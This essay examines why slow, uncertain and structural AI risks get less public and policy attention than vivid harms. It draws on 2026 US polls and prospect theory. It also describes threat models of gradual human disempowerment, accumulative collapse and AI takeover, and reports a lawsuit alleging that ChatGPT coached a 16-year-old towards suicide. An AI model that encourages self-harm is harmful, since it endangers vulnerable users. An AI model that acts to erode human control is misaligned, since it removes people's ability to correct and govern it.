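# Public and policy attention to slow, probabilistic and structural risks from advanced AI

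## What slow, probabilistic and structural AI risks are, and what attention means

Some risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) take the form of vivid harms, which are concrete, recent and easy to picture, and usually have a known victim or place. Others build up over years, exist so far only as a chance that experts dispute, or grow out of competition among many companies and governments. People who study these slow, uncertain or diffuse risks often complain that the public and policymakers give them too little attention. The complaint doesn't distinguish between several kinds of risk and several kinds of attention, and it assumes some idea of how much attention would be right.

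Two cases show the contrast. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. In September his father, Matthew Raine, told a Senate subcommittee that the chatbot had become Adam's closest companion and had coached him towards his death (*Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, 2025). OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied responsibility. According to PolitiFact's *Chatbots’ ‘friend’-like qualities draw scrutiny*, the company responded that Adam had shown risk factors long before he used ChatGPT and had broken its terms of use.

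Lawmakers moved quickly on chatbots. In October 2025 California's governor signed SB 243, which requires companion chatbot platforms to have protocols for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind minors to take breaks. The announcement from Governor Gavin Newsom's office, *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California’s leadership in protecting children* (2025), mentions "truly horrific and tragic examples" but names no child, so the law should not be credited to this one death. In other cases, Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed in principle to settle several families' lawsuits, including one over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III, with no admission of liability, Fortune (2026) reported. State legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). In October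 2026, eight states sued OpenAI and New York banned a dozen kinds of chatbot behaviour with children, as the Associated Press reported in *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026).

The other case has not happened and may never happen. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a future in which AI takes over more and more of the work and decisions that keep an economy and a state running. People still shop and vote, but the economy and the state depend on them less each year, and their influence shrinks until they can no longer get it back. This would not happen on a particular date, and there would be no family to testify about it. CBS News presented the idea to a general audience under the headline "The AI doom scenario you've never heard of".

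Psychology may partly explain why a death like Adam Raine's moves people faster than a scenario like gradual disempowerment, but there are also practical reasons. The death has already happened, there is a company to sue, and the remedy fits into a short bill. Gradual disempowerment is still a forecast, and Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. A level-headed legislator might therefore deal with chatbots first.

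### Slow, probabilistic, structural

A slow risk is one whose harm builds up gradually rather than happening at a single moment. One example is the loss of human skills, such as a society gradually forgetting how to train accountants. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in abilities they think machines will soon have, which can start well before the machines have them.

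A probabilistic risk is a harm that people have not yet seen and know only as a chance, often with a disputed probability. Human extinction caused by AI is the obvious example. Basu, in *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance above 10% within the next decade. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, notes that the outlooks of leading figures such as Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton range from highly optimistic to highly pessimistic. Nobody can settle the probability by looking up how often it has happened, as insurers can with car crashes.

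A structural risk comes from how AI changes incentives, competition or power among many actors, rather than from a single accident or misuse. Analysts used to sort AI risks into misuse, where someone uses a system to do harm (such as making a deepfake), and accident, where a system behaves as nobody intended (such as a self-driving car misreading the road). In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that this sorting focuses attention on the last step in the causal chain, the bad user or the faulty machine. After an avalanche, they suggest, it may be more useful to ask how the slope got so steep than what set it off. They propose asking whether the danger would mostly go away if one person had better motives or took more care. If anyone else in that position would have felt the same pressure and done much the same thing, the cause lies in the situation.

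Their clearest example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side keeping weapons that would survive a first strike. If AI made it much easier to find and track an enemy's missiles and submarines, a government that feared for its own weapons would have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. AI would then have made war more likely, even if the war involved no autonomous weapons and no malfunction.

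What looks like a plain accident can also have structural causes. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They worried that an oversensitive car would look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

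It is therefore more useful to ask whether any harm, including a vivid one, has a structural cause than to treat "structural" as a third category. Raine in effect identified such a cause in his son's death when he told senators that OpenAI had squeezed months of safety testing into one week to beat Google to market. If he is right, competition between companies was also a cause of one of the most vivid AI harms of 2025, and a law about suicide protocols does not address that competition.

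### Two accounts of a slow catastrophe

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Most writing on the subject describes a single disaster. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis, in which an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent system, ends humanity or permanently cripples it. She proposes an alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions accumulate and weaken society's resilience until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

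She illustrates it with a story set in 2040. Fabricated media have made public debate almost impossible, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, household devices give hackers a way in, and surveillance has eroded trust in government. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people who already distrusted each other riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

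An accumulative catastrophe still happens at a particular moment, but the fragility that leads to it grows slowly. This matters for attention because a blackout would make headlines, but the years of decay before it might not.

One objection to Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is that humanity has survived the collapse of civilisations before. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, citing COVID-19 as a local crisis that quickly became global. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks now spread fast, but the world recovered from it, and her hypothesis requires a collapse with no recovery.

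Gradual disempowerment can happen without a blackout. Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies and states currently serve people fairly well, and they give two reasons. People deliberately steer these systems by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Less visibly, the systems also depend on people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic output, and about 60% of output has gone to pay for labour for over a century. Governments depend on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and police, which puts some limit on how badly they can treat them. That limit weakens if AI does the work, including that of soldiers and police, and its owners' profits supply the taxes. The nearest existing parallel is the rentier state, which lives on oil revenue and so has less need to listen to its citizens.

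People can lose influence to AI without anyone wanting that outcome. A firm that insists on close human oversight falls behind one that delegates to AI, and governments face the same pressure from rival governments. Obvious remedies can also backfire. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can eat, but the government they rely on no longer needs their work or their taxes.

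*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows that people could stay numerous and prosperous while permanently losing influence over where civilisation goes. By its definition, the loss is permanent only if people have no realistic means of restoring that influence. This could happen even if each AI system did just what its owner asked, so it doesn't require loss of control in the usual sense, where AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them.

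Jedlička complains that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes only feedback that makes matters worse, and that the societies in both accounts slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He doubts that people would be so passive. His complaint is a little harsh on Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people would not notice and coordinate. They answer that companies would use their growing economic power to shape politics and public opinion. This is an argument about what could happen, and it does not establish that resistance would lose. Anyone who expects strong resistance should think gradual disempowerment less likely. The attention people pay to the risk therefore helps determine how large it is.

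### The properties come apart

"Slow", "probabilistic" and "structural" describe different properties of neglected risks, and a risk can have one without having all three. An AI takeover might be over in days, and films like Terminator have made it easy to picture, but it is hard to handle because informed people disagree widely about its probability. The nuclear crisis that Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe has structural causes but could also be over in an afternoon.

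Job loss is among the most common worries about AI, which shows that slow and structural risks do not always go unnoticed. It spreads over years, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe list it among AI's structural effects because it happens as AI makes replacing workers with capital more and more attractive. Presumably it gets attention partly because everyone knows what losing a job would mean for them. Job loss is also an early stage of gradual disempowerment, but worrying about it does not show that someone is worried about disempowerment, since they can worry a great deal about wages without considering the political leverage people have because their work is needed.

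Rating each risk on several scales avoids some of this confusion. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses scales such as whether anyone intends the harm and whether one agent or many cause it. It rates gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many agents and no single defining event. Claims that a risk is neglected also need to consider its properties separately. If people overlook a risk that is slow, disputed and structural, any of those properties, or something else, could be the reason.

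### Steps of attention

Attention has parts too, and it helps to put them in order.

- Awareness: people have heard of the risk at all. When the Raines got into their son's phone, they expected to find bullying or trouble with social media. The dangers of ChatGPT, Raine testified, "were not on our radar".
- Concern: how worried people say they are when someone asks them.
- Salience: how high the issue ranks against other issues, for example in deciding a vote.
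- Mobilisation: the step from concern to action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. The Raines sued, and then flew to Washington.
- Agenda status: whether officials are actively considering the issue for decision, as legislators do when they hold hearings or take up a bill.
- Decision: officials adopt a law, a rule or a budget, or decide against one.

A risk can get a lot of attention at one step and little at the next. By late 2026 most Americans say they are worried about AI and human survival, yet AI ranks low among the issues that decide their votes. It would be wrong, or at least incomplete, to call the public alarmed based only on the first finding or indifferent based only on the second.

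Risks also do not have to go through the steps in order. The announcement from Governor Gavin Newsom's office that covered the chatbot law listed 16 bills, including SB 53, which is aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. California's legislators passed SB 53 without waiting for a victim or for AI to become a leading election issue.

A popular view holds that policymakers put conspicuous but minor problems ahead of serious but obscure ones. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) disputes this view, arguing that short-sightedness not only misdirects attention but also drives disempowerment. In its account, outrage makes human deliberation look inefficient, so delegating to machines seems reasonable, and people who stop making decisions lose the ability to contest them. This may be right, but it is a series of conjectures about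 a future government, and each needs its own evidence. The popular view has a more basic gap, because it depends on someone judging which problems are minor.

### Too little compared with what?

The simplest benchmark starts from the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Kasirzadeh lists this as one of four common meanings of "risk" and gives an example. If a language model gives wrong medical advice in 1% of consultations, and the average liability claim costs $500,000, the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation.

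For deciding where effort should go, that is not quite enough. An enormous risk that nobody can reduce is a poor use of anyone's time. So the benchmark needs a third factor:

benefit of extra effort = probability × size of harm × share of the risk that the effort removes

Suppose a vivid harm will certainly kill 500 people over the next decade, and a given budget would prevent 40% of those deaths, saving 200 lives. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that AI kills a billion people over the same decade, and that the same budget would remove one ten-thousandth of that risk. The expected toll is 10 million, so the expected saving is 1,000 lives, and on this benchmark a government that spends the whole budget on the vivid harm is neglecting the AI risk. If the chance were one in a million instead of 1%, the expected saving would be a tenth of a life, and the same spending would not count as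 neglect.

This is why people who reject the estimates also reject the charge. They put different numbers into the same formula, and they need not be callous or short-sighted to do so. The probability is only one of the numbers they can dispute. Someone may accept the danger but doubt that effort helps, because they think a company or country that holds back lets a rival get ahead. Basu takes that problem seriously but concludes that governments should seek a global agreement. For gradual disempowerment, even the size of the harm is open to argument, because people must first judge which forms of influence matter, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges. Some people consider a comfortable life with no say in anything a catastrophe, while others consider it acceptable.

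Others refuse to put in numbers at all, and with some reason. Kasirzadeh herself warns that the data behind such estimates can be scarce or unreliable when a risk has no precedent. But anyone who calls current attention adequate or excessive is also relying on an estimate, usually an unstated one, so refusing to estimate does not show that current attention is about right.

A more modest criticism, which does not depend on experts' estimates, is that people give a risk less priority than their own stated worry would suggest. Even this criticism can be wrong. A voter may be frightened of AI and still vote on grocery prices because neither candidate has a plan for AI, or because she doubts that either could carry one out.

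## What polls show about concern, priority and votes

Several pollsters asked Americans about AI in the weeks before the November 2026 midterm elections. Nearly three quarters of adults said they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but fewer than half of voters called AI very important to their vote. This gap is partly real and partly a result of how pollsters phrase their questions and count the answers.

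### How worried people say they are

On 30 September, the Quinnipiac University Poll reported in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that 73% of US adults were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% can honestly say she is very concerned that it could happen, so the result doesn't show that 73% think a catastrophe is likely.

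Asked to choose, 52% of respondents in the same poll were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. The poll came out after a round of warnings about rogue AI agents, which may have raised the numbers on survival. But 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, a share that had barely changed since March, so at least the general mood did not depend on that month's news.

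CBS News's *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults conducted with the pollster YouGov on 16–18 September, found the same order of fears. A majority worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use the models to harm others. Some people must therefore hold both fears, so it would be a mistake to assume that Quinnipiac's 52% dismiss the danger from autonomous AI.

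### What people want done

Even more people support rules for AI than worry about it. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 91% said it was important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported in the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 64% said AI is moving too fast. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and roughly as many said the same about protecting workers. This suggests that the public is concerned about loss of control as well as jobs.

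When the Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options on the pace of AI development, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose to slow down. CBS News found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely. The two results are compatible because a conditional halt is a much milder proposal than a permanent one.

In the CBS results, most respondents wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China, but the general preference was also to slow AI down. Respondents could express both preferences without having to choose between them. Both could be met if the two countries agreed to slow down together and the US stayed ahead. Without an agreement, a government might have to give one of them up.

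### How AI ranks as a voting issue

The best evidence on how much AI matters to voters comes from a survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), published on 8 October. It asked registered voters how important each of 16 issues was to their vote. AI ranked eleventh, with 44% calling it very important. The economy ranked first, with 84%.

| Issue | Very important to their vote |
|---|---|
| The economy | 84% |
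| The future of democracy | 73% |
| Healthcare | 68% |
| Immigration | 59% |
| Abortion | 46% |
| Gun policy | 45% |
| Artificial intelligence | 44% |
| Environment and climate policy | 41% |

AI ranked eleventh, but it was within two points of abortion and gun policy, both prominent issues. Among those backing Democratic candidates, 54% called AI very important, compared with 34% of those backing Republicans.

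The contrast with 73% also shrinks when the polls are compared like for like. That figure includes people who were only "somewhat" concerned, while Pew's 44% leaves out people who called AI somewhat important. If we count only the strongest answer in each poll, 38% of adults were very concerned about human survival and 44% of registered voters called AI very important. Those levels are similar, and AI ranks low because voters also feel strongly about many other issues.

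The 44% who call AI very important include people who care about it for any reason, such as jobs, chatbots or electricity bills. Voters who base their choice on the risk to human survival are presumably included in the 44%, but they probably make up far less than that. None of these polls lists existential risk as a separate voting issue.

In the exit poll that CBS News (2026) published, voters had to pick their most important issue from a list. The economy came first, followed by the state of democracy. Most voters in the AP Voter Poll, a survey of about 80,000 voters, also named one of those two as the top issue facing the country, according to *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (Boston 25 News, 2026).

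In another exit poll result, over half of voters called "AI data centers" a major factor (CBS News, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026). But that item combines concerns about data centers with concerns about AI itself. A voter angry about her electricity bill and a voter who fears losing control of AI would give the same answer, and there is no way to tell how many of each there were. Even with both concerns combined, "over half" is modest for this poll, since roughly nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor and about as many said the same of the cost of living.

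The Pew Research Center asked separately about data centres and found that 61% of registered voters disliked political leaders who support building them nearby, while only 8% liked such leaders. Among voters backing Republicans, 44% disliked them and 14% liked them. The questions about data centres and AI differ, so comparing their results doesn't show which issue voters care about more. Voters can also easily dislike a politician's position without changing their vote because of it. A safer conclusion is that voters can judge a politician by their position on a proposed data centre, whereas few candidates have a recognisable position on loss of control.

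AI's low rank as a voting issue may also be partly specific to the United States, and it may not last. GZERO Media (2026) reported on a June poll by the firm Public First in more than a dozen countries, rich and poor, where AI ranked ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries as a source of anxiety. The poll measured anxiety rather than voting priorities, so it doesn't contradict Pew. But the importance voters give an issue can change quickly. Between 2022 and 2026, the share of Democratic voters who called the economy very important rose from 65% to 88%.

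### How wording changes the answers

GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, warns in *What does the public think about AI* that poll results on AI depend heavily on how pollsters frame the question, whom they sample and when they ask. The polling company Verasight surveyed 1,509 US adults between 30 July and 4 August 2025. For example, it reported that 85% were concerned about "loss of human oversight in AI use" (*People worry about losing human oversight of AI*), but 69% were concerned about "AI dominating humans" (*People worry AI could dominate humans*).

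A newspaper summary could describe either phrase as loss of control, but their poll results differ by 16 points. This is at least partly because the phrases describe different things. If a company lets software reject job applicants without anyone checking, it has lost some human oversight, but no machine is dominating anyone.

The answer scale matters as much as the phrase. Verasight offered one unconcerned answer, "not at all", and three concerned ones, "somewhat", "very" and "extremely". Mildly uneasy people had little choice but to answer "somewhat", which counted towards the headline figure. Quinnipiac offered two concerned answers and two unconcerned ones. If we count only the "very" and "extremely" answers, Verasight's 85% falls to 58% and its 69% falls to 41%, which is close to Quinnipiac's 38% for the threat to human survival.

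Polls can also exaggerate support when they ask people whether they support or oppose a single proposal, because some people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer puts to them, especially if they have no firm opinion. The usual remedy for this agreement bias is to make people choose between two opposing positions. *UK Compass* reports the results of such a question from a survey that Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights ran in Britain in December 2025. In that survey, 85% said that the UK needs stronger laws to make AI safe and secure, and only 10% preferred to rely on voluntary industry guidelines. The Quinnipiac poll was American, but it found nearly the same level of support, 86%, so agreement bias probably doesn't explain much of the demand for regulation.

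Open questions get different answers from prompted ones because a prompt reminds people of risks they may not have thought about for months. Civiqs, in *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), polled over 10,000 Americans between April and August 2025 and asked why they considered AI unsafe. In their own words, respondents mainly said that AI produces inaccurate information, that bad actors can use it and that there isn't enough control and regulation. Human extinction was not among the main reasons. People can sincerely worry about extinction when a pollster raises it but seldom think about it otherwise.

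Finally, respondents can rate every issue very important, and many come close. Adding up the percentages for Pew's 16 issues shows that the average voter called about eight of them very important. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, call this problem "top-box inflation". They prefer to show respondents four items at a time and have them pick the most and least compelling, because this forces trade-offs. Voting also forces trade-offs, which is a reason to trust pick-one questions more than ratings when predicting elections. But a pick-one question records no concern about an issue that is everybody's third choice.

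### Earlier readings, and a fall that probably did not happen

The gap between believing in a risk from AI and worrying about it had already appeared in 2023, when the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed US adults. Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* reports that 9% of respondents thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% thought so for the next 50 years. Yet 72% worried little or not at all about AI in everyday life, and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more.

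People can think a danger is likely without worrying about it much, as many do with cancer and heart disease. Wilson is therefore wrong to argue that if 22% think extinction at least moderately likely, at least 22% ought to worry a lot. The question about everyday life measures how often a danger comes to mind, while the one about likelihood measures what people believe when they stop to think. The 22% figure is also uncertain, because 44% called extinction by AI very or somewhat likely in a similar YouGov poll that Wilson cites.

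Attitudes to AI in general do seem to have become more negative since then. In 2023, according to Rethink Priorities, people generally expected more good than harm from AI. By 2025, the Pew Research Center (2025) found Americans much more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life. In September 2026, 53% expected more harm than good, while 34% expected more good than harm. The pollsters asked different questions, so the size of the change is uncertain. In *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, Schiff, Ahn and colleagues (2025) point out the lack of studies that repeat the same questions over time.

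That lack makes it easy for a false trend to circulate. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that public concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years, even as campaigners talked more about existential risk. It attributes this claim to the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for public engagement with AI. If the fall were real, it would be good evidence that warnings about extinction backfire.

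The claim that concern halved in two years is probably not true, or at least Seismic did not measure it. In June 2025 the foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland). A single survey can't show a two-year fall without an older poll for comparison, and the Verasight results show that a change of wording can distort such a comparison. The key findings in the press release for Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) don't mention a fall, and a halving of concern would have been a striking omission. The strongest evidence against the claim is that Trippenbach and colleagues, several of whom work at Seismic, cite the foundation's own report when they describe concern about loss of control as "holding steady" at around 60% in various polls. They have no obvious motive to hide a fall, since they argue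 that extinction is a poor theme for mobilising the public and a collapse in concern would have helped their case. Unless someone produces matching questions from two dates, the steady 60% is the better figure to use.

The Seismic Foundation found that 60% of respondents were concerned about AI replacing human relationships and 57% about AI causing mass unemployment. Concern about loss of control was at a similar level. But when respondents compared AI with other problems, they ranked it below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, Trippenbach and colleagues report. The combination of wide concern and low ranking seen in autumn 2026 was thus already present in five countries a year earlier.

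### What pollsters ask about structural risks

Pollsters ask about structural risks less often, and usually about only parts of them. The most direct attempt is Travis M.'s *Study Report*, published by the website Clearer Thinking. In October 2025, its 403 respondents, all Americans recruited online, rated their concern about 16 possible effects of AI on a scale from 0 to 4. These included concentration of power, inequality and the ceding of more and more control to AIs, with the example of humans no longer making major decisions that affect millions of people. That last item is close to gradual disempowerment, but it leaves out the economic dependence that Kulveit and colleagues emphasise.

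On average, people were more than "somewhat concerned" about all three, but they were clearly more concerned about misinformation, scams and authoritarian control, which took the top three places. Authoritarian control and concentration of power both involve AI giving some people power over others. Authoritarian control may have caused more concern because it has an obvious villain, but 403 respondents and one item for each risk provide only tentative evidence for this.

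In the same study, people who were worried about one item tended to be worried about the rest, and a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. A high rating for concentration of power may therefore reflect general unease about AI as much as any view about power.

The British survey gives firmer evidence that people have a view about who will gain from AI. In *UK Compass*, 68% said AI would mainly benefit "the wealthiest households and corporations", and 10% said it would benefit the working or middle class. This belief is about the distribution of power and money, a central concern of structural risk, and people can hold it without technical knowledge. But it is also a familiar complaint about the economy, now applied to AI, and people who hold it, like those who worry about job loss, may not also worry about gradual disempowerment.

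The same survey asked separately how likely people thought various outcomes were and how much those outcomes concerned them. Loss of privacy and the replacement of low-paid jobs scored high on both. People thought biological weapons and AI control of nuclear weapons were less likely, but were still very concerned about them. So the public does not simply ignore harms it considers improbable, at least when a pollster names them.

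People also worry more for society than for themselves. In the Travis M. study, 55% expressed high concern about AI's effects on society and 35% about its effects on their own lives. Job loss follows a similar pattern. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026), 27% of US workers worried that technology could make their own jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year, while 57% of people in Seismic's survey were concerned about mass unemployment. The populations differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the concern in these polls is for other people.

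### Where attention drops

People say they are worried about loss of control and human survival, and they want rules, but they rank other issues higher. Lack of awareness doesn't explain this, since only about 5% of Verasight's respondents said they were unfamiliar with either risk.

One defence of the public is that polls record some concern about AI under other issues. A voter who fears that AI will take her job may pick the economy from a list, and one who fears deepfakes may pick democracy. Trippenbach and colleagues make a version of this argument, describing AI as part of a wider set of pressures that make life less stable. The argument is plausible for jobs and inequality but weak for existential risk, which doesn't fit under any of Pew's other headings.

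*UK Compass* suggests that anxiety about AI is already changing votes, because people who have left the governing Labour Party are markedly more concerned about AI than those who have stayed. This difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because women are more worried about AI than men and have also left Labour faster, and distrust of the government could easily cause both the worry and the departures. *UK Compass* does not claim that AI is the only cause.

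For structural risks, it is less clear from the polls where the drop occurs. They show concern about concentrated power and unequal gains, but their lists of voting issues leave these risks out, so we don't know how voters would rank them. None of these surveys can measure mobilisation, which requires observing what people do.

AI may also have low salience because many voters don't trust one party more than the other on it, rather than because they have judged it unimportant. According to the Los Angeles Times, about 4 in 10 Americans trust neither party on AI, and nearly 2 in 10 trust both equally. Well over half the public therefore has no obvious way to act on a worry about AI by choosing between Republicans and Democrats.

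## How people weigh small and uncertain probabilities

Prospect theory, the best-known psychological theory of choice under risk, predicts that people tend to give a small chance of a loss more weight than it deserves when they read it as a plain number. This is almost the opposite of what a common explanation for AI's low rank among voting issues assumes, which is that people round the small chance of a catastrophe down to nothing and vote on grocery prices instead. People can still neglect small chances, but there must be a different reason when they do.

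### Prospect theory step by step

Expected utility theory multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed prospect theory in 1979 because people's choices kept departing from that rule. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) revised the theory and estimated its parameters from an experiment.

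According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, rather than by the total they end up with. A woman whose salary falls from $90,000 to $80,000 feels a loss, even though she still earns more than a neighbour whose salary has just risen to $60,000.

A value function then converts each gain or loss into a subjective value. A gain of x has a value of x^0.88, and a loss of x has a value of −2.25 × x^0.88. Because the exponent is below 1, each further dollar matters a little less than the last, and doubling a loss makes it feel about 1.8 times as bad. The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency for a loss to hurt more than an equal gain pleases. The median participant in the experiment accepted a bet with an even chance of losing $100 only if the other outcome was a gain of at least $202.

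Finally, people multiply this value by a decision weight and not by the probability itself. For losses, the weight of a probability p is:

w(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

| Probability of the loss | Decision weight |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
| 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 80% | 67% |

People overweight small chances and underweight large ones. For losses, the switch comes at a little under 40%. The weight people give a chance changes fastest near 0% and 100%. Going from no risk to a 5% risk adds 11 points of weight, while going from 45% to 50% adds three.

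Suppose someone must choose between losing $5 for certain and a 5% chance of losing $100. Both cost $5 on average. The sure loss comes to 5^0.88, or 4.1. The gamble comes to 100^0.88 multiplied by about 0.11, the weight given to a 5% chance, or 6.4. The loss-aversion factor of 2.25 applies to both options, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The gamble feels worse, so she takes the sure loss, much as people do when they buy insurance.

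Now suppose the choice is between losing $80 for certain and an 80% chance of losing $100. The sure loss comes to 47.3 and the gamble to only 38.5, so she gambles, although both options again have the same average loss.

The numbers come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each spent three hours choosing between gambles and sure amounts on a computer. The group was small, but 22 of them showed the same pattern. They were cautious about unlikely losses and took chances with likely ones, and did the reverse with gains. The formula implies that a person would pay about $8 to avoid a 5% chance of losing $100, and the students' median answer was $8.

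So in its plain form the theory predicts that people will give too much attention to small stated risks. If a voter accepted Hubinger's minimum of a 10% chance of extinction within a decade, she would make choices as if the chance were 17%.

Tversky and Kahneman describe their formula as a good approximation only for probabilities between 5% and 95%. At 1%, it implies that people would pay $5 to escape a possible loss of $200 and $10 to escape a loss of $400, while the students' median answers were $3 and $14. Both answers are above the average losses of $2 and $4, so the students did overweight a 1% chance, but not by the amounts the formula predicts. The prediction that people are cautious about unlikely losses also applies only when the outcomes are not extreme, and human extinction is about as extreme as an outcome can be. The theory is good evidence against the claim that people always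 ignore small chances, but it doesn't measure how they weigh a small chance of human extinction.

The same curve implies that a group's total felt harm depends on how the risk is spread, even when the number of victims is fixed. Suppose one person out of 100 must suffer some harm. If everyone knows it will be Bob, his chance is 100% and the group's decision weights add up to 1. If a coin toss decides between Bob and Chloe, each faces a 50% chance and the weights add up to 0.91. If all 100 people draw lots, each faces a 1% chance that feels like 4%, and the weights add up to about 4. Heidari, Barocas and colleagues (2021) generalise this kind of example in *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes* and find that a policymaker who wants to minimise felt harm should concentrate the risk on a few people without making anyone a certain victim.

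They think this helps explain a change to the American military draft. Men used to be eligible for conscription from age 18 until they turned 26. A later system called up 20-year-olds first, so most men could stop worrying after a year. The army needed as many recruits as before, but fewer people worried about being drafted.

In this model, spreading a risk thinly increases the total worry, which appears to contradict the complaint that people overlook widely spread risks. But the model assumes that each of the 100 people notices a 1% chance. If they all round it down to zero, the total falls from 4 to zero.

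### Chances that never enter the choice

The weighting formula never gives a possible outcome zero weight. Extended far beyond the data, it would treat a one-in-a-million chance as if it were about 70 times as large. If people ignore such a chance, they must do so before weighing it. Prospect theory allows for this because it divides a choice into two phases. People first form a picture of the options and their possible outcomes, then evaluate that picture. A possibility left out of the picture gets no weight. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them, and their theory doesn't predict which.

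An old gambling puzzle shows what this kind of neglect might look like. Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul one ducat if that happens on the first toss, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds half a ducat to the average winnings, and the number of tosses has no limit, so the average winnings are infinite. Yet nobody would pay much to play. The mathematician Nicholas Bernoulli, who posed the puzzle in 1713, suggested that people treat a game of more than five tosses as impossible for practical purposes.

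Experimenters later offered people shortened versions of the game with different maximum prizes. Adding rounds with a probability below 1 in 16 and a prize above 16 euros did not change what people would pay. *People neglect small probability events*, an undated forum post, quotes this result and applies it to AI. According to the post, arguing about how likely an AI catastrophe is often wastes time, because the real source of disagreement is that many people discount anything below some threshold of likelihood or clarity.

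The economist Robin Hanson, whose commentary on the experiment the post quotes, doubted that a general neglect of chances below 5% could explain the result. He suspected that people limit how many possibilities they consider at one time. His account fits polls about AI better, since few people mention extinction in their own words but most express concern when a question raises it. If people discarded every chance below 5%, the question shouldn't make them worry, but it could if they just hadn't been considering extinction.

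A cut-off also can't explain the indifference of people who think the chance is well above it. In surveys from 2023, between a fifth and two fifths of Americans thought extinction by AI was at least moderately likely. One commenter on the forum post puts the existential risk from AI above 5% and advises campaigners to defend that figure directly, because "a small probability is still worth addressing" sounds like the defence of a weak case.

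Ignoring very small chances of huge outcomes can also be a sensible defence against exploitation. In a problem that philosophers and forum writers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands your wallet and promises an astronomically large reward, or threatens an astronomically large harm. However unlikely you think the story is, the stranger can name stakes large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Anyone who always acted on expected value would therefore be easy to exploit.

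The post also quotes the mathematician John Baez on why he would not give $100,000 to an AI risk charity. He said finding one he trusted would take work, and that people with limited time naturally put off weighing options with a very low chance of success. His reason concerns the chance that the money would help rather than the chance of disaster, so better evidence about the charity might persuade someone like him more than better evidence about the danger.

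### Thresholds in insurance

Outside the laboratory, the clearest signs of a threshold come from insurance. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) reviews research by economists and psychologists and reports wide agreement that people buy too little insurance against rare catastrophes. This seems at first to conflict with the worked example, in which a person gladly pays to avoid a 5% chance of losing $100.

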